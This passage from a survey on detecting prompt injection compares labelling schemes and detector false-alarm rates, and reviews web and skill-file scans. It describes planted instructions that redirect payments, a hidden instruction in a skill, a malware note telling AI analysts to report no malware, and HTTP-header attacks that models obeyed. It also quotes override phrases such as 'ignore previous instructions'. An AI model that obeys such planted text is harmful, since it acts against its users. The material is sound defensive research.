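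Chang and colleagues also tested whether language models could assign their labels, by comparing their labelling system's output with human labels on 1,049 attacks from three benchmarks. The system used fixed rules for fragmentation and interpretability and a language model as judge for most of the other dimensions. It left out the source label because the test did not cover trust policies. Agreement was complete on the two dimensions with fixed rules, as one would expect. The four judges they tried differed mainly on dimensions that required interpreting the task.

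In one disagreement, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the planted instruction asked for a different transfer whose text would reveal the user's music subscription. The judge called this on-topic because both were payments, but the human label was off-topic because the payments had different purposes. Chang and colleagues similarly count a hotel booking and a flight booking as separate topics, but note that an agent's provider could draw the line elsewhere. A "yes" for topic relation therefore has no fixed meaning until someone decides how broadly to read the user's request.

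Labelling all 1,049 attacks with the least expensive judge cost $0.91. At that rate, labelling the 76,755 texts in PIGuard's training set would cost less than $70, although longer texts would cost more. The need for context is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the judge cannot label topic relation, intended effect or task completion for a text with no user task attached.

Gong and colleagues also start from the user's task, but label the result the attacker wants. They take a legitimate answer or action and have a language model propose changes to it, along with instructions that might cause them. In one banking example, the user asks for a recurring payment equal to the usual Spotify bill, and the correct action is a payment of 50 on April 1. Scheduling it for April 2 is an example of an incorrect target, and raising the amount to 51 is an example of a harmful one. A detector given only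 a request to schedule a payment of 51 would have no basis for flagging it, because another user might owe that amount.

The harmful label applies the same written policy to every text. Gong and colleagues based their criteria on the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic and fixed them before they built the attacks. An outcome can count as harmful under these criteria even if the agent completes the user's task correctly. In their example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop that leaves out private contact details. An announcement with the wrong starting time is incorrect, while an accurate one that includes the organiser's private phone number is harmful.

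The two labels can overlap, and they don't cover every violation. For instance, the book promotion in text (c) could fit neither label if the user still gets an accurate summary of the reviews and the promotion does no real damage.

Human reviewers confirmed most of these labels. Gong and colleagues had three experts check 600 of the targets that had passed automatic screening, and took the majority vote. For question answering, summarisation and similar tasks, the experts confirmed 91.3% of the incorrect targets and 86.7% of the harmful ones. For agent tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 92.0%. The harmful targets had the lower rate in both settings, but the confidence intervals overlap. The experts saw only targets that had passed the screening, so these figures don't show how many genuine violations it had rejected.

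Labelling harmful and incorrect targets separately revealed a difference between models that would not have shown up if only harm had been labelled. Given three attempts per language task, attacks with harmful targets succeeded on 4.1% of samples against Claude Opus 5 and 4.3% against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Attacks with incorrect targets succeeded on 19.2% and 9.6%, respectively. The two models were about equally resistant to harmful requests, but Claude Opus 5 was twice as likely to accept a planted error.

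### Properties that depend on how the operator set up the system

An email that says "Please get back to me with the IPO details" may be an ordinary request from a colleague but an attack from a stranger. In Chang and colleagues' scheme, the source label records which senders, websites or files the system trusts. Two companies with different policies could therefore correctly give the same email different labels.

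The source label doesn't show whether an instruction is an attack. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration where a researcher hid instructions in a legitimate "skill", a file of guidance that a user had installed for Claude. The system treated the whole file as trusted, including the hidden instructions. An email from an outside supplier, however, may contain instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. How trusted the source is affects how likely an attack is, but someone still has to compare the instruction with the user's request.

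Other properties depend on what the system can do. An instruction to remember a rule for all future tasks can change an agent's stored state only if the agent has a memory, so a labeller can rule that value out for an agent without one. Visibility depends on the interface. A detector that reads a page's full HTML can find a comment, but it also needs information about whether the user's view omits it. In McHugh's scheme, the delivery vector depends on who supplied the text, because the same words can be a direct attack in a chat box and an indirect one in an email.

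An operator could pass much of this information to a detector. The system can usually determine which tool returned a text and whether the agent has a memory. But no single source label in a public dataset would be correct for every deployment, so a developer would have to train the detector to read each deployment's policy as an input or leave the source label to a separate rule.

### Properties that appear only in the agent's behaviour

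Some labels record what an attack actually did. McHugh distinguishes the attacker's intent from the "compiled effect", which is what the product does once the model has interpreted the text. LLMail-Inject marked which submissions triggered the email tool, and later work on email agents labels attacks by the stage they reached.

Labels based on intent can differ greatly from labels based on outcome. Damianakis and Psounis count 148,514 distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject, of which only 1.4% achieved their objective. If a developer labelled these submissions by success, more than 98% would become negative examples, even though people wrote them to attack the assistant. A detector trained on those labels would learn what worked against one assistant and might let through attacks that failed against that assistant but would succeed against another.

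Chang and colleagues label what an instruction is designed to cause and recommend reporting the observed outcome separately. McHugh does the same with a 2025 malware sample containing a message that told AI analysts to report finding no malware. The message failed against the models that researchers tried, but McHugh still labels its payload as an attempt to subvert a security tool.

A detector that screens a text before the agent reads it can't observe the outcome. A developer could run an agent on example texts and train the detector to predict the results, but those results would depend on the agent and the tasks the developer chose.

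### Which properties could separate attacks from benign text

The four schemes mostly describe texts that someone has already identified as attacks. McHugh says the model is for classifying and identifying attacks, "not to guide guardrail construction". The table sorts the properties by the information needed to label them and shows whether each could help a detector tell attacks from harmless text.

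| Information needed | Property | Could it separate attacks from benign text? |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | Instruction manipulation | No, because any plain command has it |
| Text alone | The other five PIAtlas classes; context-break | In part, if benign texts rarely have them |
| Text alone | Conditionality, fragmentation, interpretability | Hardly, because ordinary guides contain conditions, refer to other pages and use foreign languages |
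| Text and the user's request | Topic relation, intended effect, original-task completion | Not as defined, because both values describe attacks |
| Text, the user's request and the original material | Incorrect outcome | Yes, for attacks that falsify a result |
| Text, the user's request and a fixed harm policy | Harmful outcome | Yes, for attacks that seek harm |
| The operator's trust policy and set-up | Source label, visibility, state modification, delivery vector | In part, because trusted sources can carry attacks and untrusted ones can carry useful instructions |
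| The agent's later behaviour | Compiled effect, success of the attack | Yes, for successful attacks, but only after the agent has read the text |

PIAtlas shows the problem most clearly because it could give the same label to routine setup, an unwanted advertisement and the theft of a file. The README in (a), the book promotion in (c) and the calendar entry in (d) all contain commands, and if their wording is plain, each receives only the instruction manipulation class. The article in (b) would also receive at least this class if annotators counted its quotation.

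The other five classes are more promising because ordinary texts are less likely to contain, say, a fake tool result. If 1% of harmless tool outputs passed the test for structural spoofing, which about 35% of the benchmark templates pass, a positive result would multiply the odds of an attack by about 35. If half of all harmless outputs contained a command, a positive result for instruction manipulation, which nearly every attack has, would only double the odds. Both rates for harmless outputs are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones on the kinds of text the detector will screen.

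Even a reliable spoofing label would miss most attacks, since almost 65% of the benchmark templates contain no spoofing. Attackers can also leave out every conspicuous feature. Gong and colleagues used single instructions with no template or jailbreak, and many of these would probably receive only the instruction manipulation label. Some still worked against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. With three attempts per language task, injections with incorrect targets succeeded on 36.7% of samples, compared with 3.2% for a set with unrelated targets.

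McHugh's labelling rules have a related difficulty. Under them, annotators label text as the carrier if it would look legitimate "even with the malicious instruction removed", so they have to know which instruction is malicious before they can apply the rule. The setup steps in a harmless README are also requests for tool calls, which would fit the definition of a payload. A detector trained to find payloads would need many such READMEs as negative examples, and annotators would need a way to decide that the commands in them were not payloads.

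Chang and colleagues use the context that this decision requires, but their scheme has no value for legitimate instructions. Its "intended effect" dimension has two values, one for instructions that change the agent's actions and one for instructions that change the content of those actions. If a user says "set up this project", a necessary step in the README makes no unauthorised change of either kind. A third value for instructions within the authorised task would let this dimension separate attacks from benign text. Jia and colleagues' distinction between aligned and misaligned instructions serves the same purpose.

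Chang and colleagues cite formal work on agent security that also comes closer to what a detector needs. This work defines four checks: whether the source has authority to give the instruction, whether the instruction serves the user's task, whether the resulting action serves that task, and whether data stays where it should. A benign text can pass all four. Chang and colleagues regard their own dimensions as a complement to such checks, used to describe an attack once the checks have established that it is one.

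A text-only detector can still check whether a text contains an instruction and whether it addresses the assistant, two of the simpler properties from the four-text table. Instructions are too common for their presence alone to identify an injection. Flagging only texts that address the assistant would clear the README in (a), but it would also miss EchoLeak, whose author wrote the instructions as if for a human reader.

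Labels that only describe attacks may still improve detection indirectly. McHugh cites an experiment by Giarrusso and colleagues in which a prompt based on a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques raised GPT-5's detection of jailbreaks from 65.9% to 78.0%. The experiment used a different taxonomy, and McHugh notes that the result doesn't validate the seven components.

Descriptive labels can also show what a test set lacks. In the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined, 19 of the 144 possible pairs of label values never occurred. They then took 40 AgentDojo attacks that had all failed against an undefended agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, and used a language model to make them conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content, sometimes changing the user's task too. The rewritten attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time. A DeBERTa detector reduced this to 7.5%, but the agent then completed only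 40% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, also reduced the success rate to 7.5%, and the agent completed 90% of the tasks.

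## False alarms in text full of instructions

How far an operator can trust a flag depends on both the base rate of attacks and the share of harmless texts that contain instructions. When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate (FPR) makes most flags wrong, and the FPR itself can rise when benign instructions are common. The base rate and the share of harmless texts with instructions can vary independently, though people often confuse them. A company's runbooks (step-by-step guides to operating its computer systems) consist mostly of commands, but an outside attacker may have no way to edit them. Almost anyone can post a product review, though reviews contain few commands.

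### Precision when attacks are rare

Let π be the base rate. Attacks that the detector flags then make up π × TPR of all screened texts, and benign texts that it flags make up (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two, which is a form of Bayes' rule:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Suppose one tool output in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. In a million outputs, the detector would flag 80 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign outputs. Its precision would be 80 / 10,079, or about 0.8%, so a reviewer would read about 125 false alarms for every attack it caught. On a test set with 42% attacks, like the AgentDojo set that Liu used, the same detector would have a precision of 98%.

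Catching more attacks barely improves precision at such a low base rate. Even if the detector caught every attack, its precision would be only 1.0%. Reducing the FPR to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 7.4%. For half of the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,500 benign outputs.

False alarms also add up over a task. If each of *n* benign outputs has the same independent chance of being flagged, the detector stops 1 − (1 − FPR)^*n* of tasks. An FPR of 1% stops 18% of tasks with 20 outputs, and an FPR of 0.1% stops 2%. AgentDojo's tasks average 3.5 outputs, and with PIGuard's FPR of 29.5% the formula gives 71% of tasks of that length stopped, while Liu measured 59.8%. Real alarms are not independent, since two calls to the same tool return text in the same format. When alarms cluster in the same tasks, the detector stops fewer tasks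 than the formula gives, and differences in task length also lower the share.

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani et al., 2025) uses the base rate to argue that a detector needs an extremely low FPR. If a model provider screens all incoming requests, many will come from people using a chatbot, who are unlikely to attack themselves, so nearly every flag on that traffic would be a false alarm. The paper therefore compares detectors by TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Its own detector caught 65.3% of attacks, and the best earlier one, Meta's Prompt Guard, caught 9.4%. If one text in 10,000 were an attack, precision would be about 6% for the PromptShield detector and 0.9% for Prompt Guard.

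Their detector had an advantage in this comparison because they trained it on another part of the same benchmark. They also excluded function calls, so the result does not show how well the detector would do on tool outputs.

### How the mix of benign texts changes the false-positive rate

A detector's FPR is an average over the benign texts in one collection. Let *q* be the share of those texts that contain instructions, *f*₁ the share of these that the detector flags, and *f*₀ the share it flags among the rest. Then

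FPR = *q*·*f*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*f*₀.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of benign texts that contain instructions and 0.2% of benign texts that don't. The table shows the results for two collections, again assuming a TPR of 80% and one attack in 10,000 texts.

| | 5% of benign texts contain instructions | 80% of benign texts contain instructions |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.7% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 1.1% | 0.1% |
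| Tasks stopped, with 20 independent outputs each | 13% | 81% |

The detector and the base rate are the same in both columns. A developer who reports a single FPR in effect fixes *q* at its test-set value. If the developer also labels which benign test texts contain an instruction, an operator can estimate *q* from a sample of local texts and calculate the FPR to expect. This works even if the detector gives only one score.

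The calculation assumes that *f*₁ and *f*₀ stay the same from one collection to the next. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found large differences even among benign texts that all resembled attacks. They trained three detectors: two fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a simpler model that uses word frequencies. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. (F1 here combines precision and recall.)

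Shire and Kim then tried every threshold, with five training runs for each language model. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. At their most favourable thresholds, the three detectors flagged 23% to 28% of them on average. The threshold that worked best on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across DeBERTa's five runs, so a threshold chosen for one run could be far from the best one for another.

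Training on hard negatives nearly eliminated false alarms on the hard negatives Shire and Kim had curated, but many remained on the public prompts, and adding more curated examples did not solve the problem. This is a reason for caution about results on curated sets such as NotInject. Shire and Kim attribute most of the false alarms to structure that resembles an injection, and a smaller share to the collection a prompt came from. They did not test whether hard negatives from the public collections would have worked better.

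The false alarm rate also varied with the subject of the text. The word-frequency detector flagged 25.2% of benign legal texts, with no loss of recall. This may be partly because legal texts contain many commands and prohibitions, but their vocabulary and layout are also unusual. Shire and Kim designed these sets to provoke false alarms, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic.

### False alarms on tool outputs without instructions

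Liu's study tests whether instructions cause the false alarms that an agent would encounter, using fifteen detectors and harmless outputs from two agent benchmarks. The 339 outputs from AgentDojo are in YAML. Liu got another 1,533, in JSON, by running the correct tool calls for τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline.

To get attacked outputs, Liu planted instructions in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run. An earlier attempt to label outputs by searching for the planted text failed because AgentDojo breaks long text into new lines, and every output with one of the attacks was labelled "benign". Correct flags on those outputs would have counted as false alarms.

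The first four columns of figures below show false alarms at each detector's default threshold. "Ordinary text" combines README files, business emails and educational web pages. For the last three columns, Liu set a separate threshold on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of the benign texts. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | FPR, ordinary text | FPR, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | TPR, AgentDojo | TPR, τ-bench | TPR, BIPIA |
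|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9 | 78.5 | 97.9 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 9.4 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6 | 12.1 | 34.0 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| Sheltron | 12.0 | 10.6 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
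| Prismor | 57.7 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 12.4 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| TestSavant-L | 3.8 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| Sentinel v2 | 17.2 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
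| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

False positive rates on the two agent benchmarks ranged from 0% to 93.1%. Detectors that flagged many benign outputs on one benchmark tended to do so on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). False positive rates on ordinary text poorly predicted those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, but two thirds of τ-bench's outputs. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of ordinary text but hardly any tool outputs.

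Detection rankings transferred much less well. The rank correlation was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and neither is statistically significant. Prismor caught 72.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron caught 20.1% and 95.2%. These figures are optimistic because Liu chose each threshold on the benign texts used for the test, and because the attacks came from fixed templates that were not adapted to a particular detector.

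The benign tool outputs that the detectors flagged contained no instructions, and the confirmation "Password updated." is typical of them. This suggests that instructions don't cause most false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's YAML and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 73.1% to 74.3%.

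Many of the false alarms on README files also came from formatting, although these files do contain instructions. The passages that PIGuard flagged were full of HTML tables, badges and links. After Liu removed the markup, the share of README passages flagged fell from 24.6% to 5.6% for PIGuard and from 9.8% to 4.2% for ProtectAI v2. Markup therefore accounts for about three quarters of PIGuard's alarms on READMEs and more than half of ProtectAI v2's. Setup commands may explain some of the rest.

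Sheltron accepts a marker that specifies the type of input text. Marking τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false positive rate (FPR) from 85.6% to 4.4%. Such changes are easy to make, but they don't fix a detector that doesn't reliably score attacks above benign texts. With the field names removed and the FPR held at 1%, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks.

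Liu traces these differences to the form of the training texts. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which explains its lead on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of outputs containing unseen attacks. Horizon-Labs' detector led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sets examined. The detector's developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions.

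More labels would not necessarily remove false alarms caused by format. A detector with a separate output for "contains an instruction" could still flag a password confirmation if its training data had none. The mistake would be easier to diagnose, because anyone can see that "Password updated." contains no instruction. The mixture formula still holds, but the groups need to be divided by format as well as by instructions.

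Giving detectors the user's request had mixed effects. When Liu added the request to Sheltron's input, the detector flagged 26.0% of AgentDojo's benign outputs instead of 10.6%, and 69.7% of τ-bench's instead of 4.4%, perhaps because its developers never trained it for that use. Liu also gave the request to two general language models and asked them whether the tool output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors.

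### Estimating how common attacks are

People sometimes read the share of texts that a detector flags as the share that are attacks. The flag rate also includes false alarms:

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

With one attack in 10,000 texts, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, the flag rate is 1.01%, about 100 times the base rate. Solving the equation for π gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

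π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% flags 3% of a collection, the estimated base rate is (3 − 2) / (80 − 2), or about 1.3%. This corrects the estimate for the whole collection but doesn't show which of the flagged texts are attacks.

The correction fails when the FPR comes from a different kind of text. Suppose that neither of the two collections in the mixture example contains any attacks. The detector flags 8.0% of the collection full of instructions. Correcting this with the 0.7% FPR measured on the other collection gives an estimate that 9% of the texts are attacks. Correcting the other collection's 0.7% with the 8.0% FPR gives an estimate of minus 10%, which is obviously wrong.

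Even an FPR measured on the right collection has to be very precise. If one text in 10,000 is an attack, the attacks add only 0.008 percentage points to the flag rate. Measuring an FPR of 1% with a standard error that small takes about 1.6 million texts known to be benign. For rare attacks, searching with narrow patterns and reading the matches is usually more practical.

### What web scans have found

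In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) did this for the security company Signals Corps. HTTP headers are lines of information that a web server sends along with a page. Browsers don't display them, but an agent's web tool may pass them to the model. Andrews examined 217 million responses, a tenth of the September 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for an AI system. Most of these headers pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file, which describes a site for language models.

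Only 30 of the sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. A detector that flagged every site whose headers addressed an AI would have a precision of 0.4%, even if it made no mistakes about whom the text addressed. A detector that matched only header names would also flag 910 sites whose headers were not meant for AI.

In a small test of three Claude models, Andrews found that the models did not act on planted headers by default. But when the user had asked them to follow any instructions from the site, they complied in seven of nine runs. With a prompt that broad, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the header's instruction fell outside the user's request.

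The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. In Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, pattern matching on 584,107 files found ten apparent classic injections, and a person who read them judged four to be genuine, or about one file in 146,000. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions similar to text (c), such as to always recommend the site's product. Counting those as attacks raises the rate to about one in 5,500. A further 3,793 files contained mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and including them raises it to about one in 150.

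Three of the six false matches came from technical pages that explained the control markers used in chat formats. The other three contained the phrase "you are now" by chance. Six false matches among more than half a million files is an FPR of about 0.001%, but Common Crawl achieved this rate with narrow patterns whose recall is unknown, so the counts are lower bounds.

Google had the same problem when it scanned web pages. The scan produced numerous false alarms, many of them from research papers, which resemble text (b), the article that quotes an attack. Google also found instructions to AI systems that it considered benign, such as a request to add relevant context to a summary. A scheme that classified pages only by whether they address an assistant would group such requests with attacks.

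Rates also depend on whether they are counted per page or per site, because a few sites with the same text on every page can raise the rate per page without much effect on the rate per site. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) describes a study by Khodayari and colleagues that confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages from only 2,042 hosts. The researchers searched for known phrasings and had preselected part of their collection, so their totals do not give a base rate for the web.

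Attacks may also become more common. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. In the example with one attack in 10,000 texts, such a rise would increase precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%.

### Agent skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. Almost every benign skill contains instructions addressed to the agent, so it would have two of the four properties in the table of texts (a) to (d). Scanners for skills look for malicious code as well as prompt injections, so their results are only a partial guide to injection detectors.

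In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the verdicts that three marketplaces published. The marketplaces had flagged 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% of their skills. The researchers then examined 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and a repository that contained it. They checked whether the skill fitted the project's code and documentation, and considered the project's age, activity and popularity. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests most of the flags were false alarms, but the check is a way of deciding what to review first, and a malicious skill that fitted well into an established project could pass it.

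*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a scan of 134,934 marketplace skills that found 82 with a hidden malicious purpose, an estimated base rate of about one in 1,650. The true rate could be higher, because the scan may have missed some and the figure excludes openly malicious skills. The next table combines this rate with results from *MalSkillBench* (2026), a test on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills.

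| Scanner | Recall | FPR | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at one in 1,650 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 71.4% | 0.15% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 93% | 0.8% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 12% |

VirusTotal's 12% is very rough because it depends on four false alarms. *MalSkillBench* attributes the weak results to scanners being unreliable at judging whether a skill's instructions serve its advertised task. A skill usually states its purpose, which a scanner can compare with the instructions, although in a malicious skill the attacker writes both. A scanner checking a tool output can rarely make a similar comparison, because the output rarely includes the user's request.

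False-positive rates vary even between two collections of skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a test in which Cisco's scanner flagged 40 of 60 benign skills (67%) with a language model and 33 without one. If we correct the 67% using the recall and false-positive rate from the larger benchmark, we estimate that 54% of these skills are malicious, when none are. The tests may have used different language models, which could explain part of the difference in false-positive rates. Another tool, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, averaged 11.7 alerts per benign skill and 6.3 per malicious one.

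The content of the instructions seems to matter. In the marketplace scan, many false alarms came from benign skills with instructions about security or secrets. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reviewed 276 serious alerts from NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. None of the alerts pointed to anything malicious, and 269 were false positives. Some came from documentation and uninstall instructions, and others from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to tell the agent not to obey it.

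## What toxicity and hate speech datasets show about splitting a label

Years before anyone built a prompt injection detector, researchers who built classifiers for abusive comments had to choose between one label and several. Most of their datasets date from 2016 to 2020. The early classifiers are obsolete, but the data is still in use. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), for example, tests a new method on one of these datasets.

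### One broad label

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) studied comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other's work. At least ten paid raters judged each comment for personal attacks or harassment. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of raters found an attack in 0.9%. To get more examples of attacks, the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these contained attacks.

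The form also let raters mark an attack as aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, or only reported or quoted. The last option would suit text (b), the article that quotes an attack phrase. But Wulczyn and colleagues did not use this information and trained their classifier on a single label. At the threshold they chose, the classifier found 63% of attacks and flagged only 0.34% of other comments. More than a third of its flags were still wrong because attacks were rare.

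*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that scored Wikipedia comments for toxicity and gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of the comments with this word were toxic, and its presence multiplied the odds that a comment was toxic by about 13. The classifier therefore had few harmless examples from which to learn to separate the word from the hostility that often came with it.

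The remedy resembled the one Li and Liu later used for trigger words. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity terms harmlessly. Nobody had to label them, because published articles are almost never toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were non-toxic. The researchers tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences and summed the gaps between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. Adding the identity-term passages reduced this total by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed, but false-positive rates still varied from term to term.

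Dialect caused similar errors. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, scored 95%.

### Hate speech and offensive language as separate classes

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) argued that earlier work had defined hate speech so broadly that it included merely offensive language. They therefore used three exclusive classes: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. They collected tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon, and at least three people labelled each one. Of 24,802 tweets, a majority of labellers chose hate speech for 5%, offensive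 for 76% and neither for 16.6%.

The classifier mistook about 5% of the offensive tweets for hate speech. Because the data had about 13 offensive tweets for every hateful one, that 5% came to roughly 960 tweets, more than the roughly 870 hateful tweets it labeled correctly. Precision for the hate class was 44% and recall was 61%, while overall precision was 91%.

Surface cues explain many of the remaining errors. The classifier missed hateful tweets that contained no slur and flagged some that quoted rap lyrics. The split also required human coders to separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, and they relied partly on vocabulary to do it. They marked a tweet criticising a sports team's racist name as hateful, probably because they skimmed it and noticed only the name. They also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as merely offensive, although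 their definition covered any targeted group.

### Six labels that can overlap

Jigsaw released another set of Wikipedia comments for a competition on the website Kaggle. Each comment can have any of six labels, or none. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) gives the counts below. The shares are based on an assumed total of about 230,000 comments, the figure in *Which one is more toxic?* (2022).

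| Label | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 21,384 | 9.3% |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 5.3% |
| Insult | 11,304 | 4.9% |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.9% |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.9% |
| Threat | 689 | 0.3% |

The rare labels are hard to test. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* uses 1,500 of these comments as its test set, which would contain four or five threats at this rate.

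*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) reports that about 10% of the 159,571 training comments have at least one label. The average over all comments is 0.2 labels, so comments with any label have about two on average. The other five labels are supposed to be subtypes of "toxic", but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments and 301 insults that were not marked toxic. If the labels are equally common in the training and test data, that is only about 4% of each group, so nearly every obscene or insulting comment is also marked toxic.

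They also averaged the word vectors (lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways) in each label's comments. The averages for "insult" and "obscene" were very close, and they saw no clear distinction between the two labels. This shows that the two kinds of comment share a vocabulary, but people might still be able to tell them apart.

Many users of the data merged the labels again. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* counts a comment as positive if it has any of the six labels. *Which one is more toxic?* gives each label a weight to rank comments by severity: 12 for severe toxic, 9 for identity hate, 8 for threat, 6 for insult, 5 for obscene and 4 for toxic. A comment that is toxic, obscene and insulting therefore scores 15, which is higher than the 12 for a toxic threat.

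### Labels that people confuse

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tested their labels before using them on 80,000 tweets, starting with seven: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. In the first round, five people labelled each of 300 tweets and could choose several kinds of abuse. In the second, usually about 20 people labelled each of the 88 tweets that the first group had found inappropriate. They mostly disagreed about which kind of abuse they saw.

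Founta and colleagues then checked which labels tended to get votes on the same tweets. In the second round, votes for "offensive" and "abusive" had a correlation of 0.32, which is unsurprising because both definitions mentioned profanity and "strongly impolite" language. The researchers merged these two labels with "aggressive". They dropped "cyberbullying" because few people chose it and it means repeated behaviour, which a single tweet cannot show. They kept "hateful", whose votes did not correlate with those of any other label. In the final data, 59% of judgements were normal, 22.5% spam, 11% abusive and 7.5% hateful.

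The evidence for this merger was mixed. In the first round, the correlation between "offensive" and "abusive" was only 0.06. Correlated votes also don't show why two labels go together. Annotators may be unable to tell them apart, or people who write one kind of abuse may often write the other too. Merging the labels loses little in the first case but discards a real distinction in the second.

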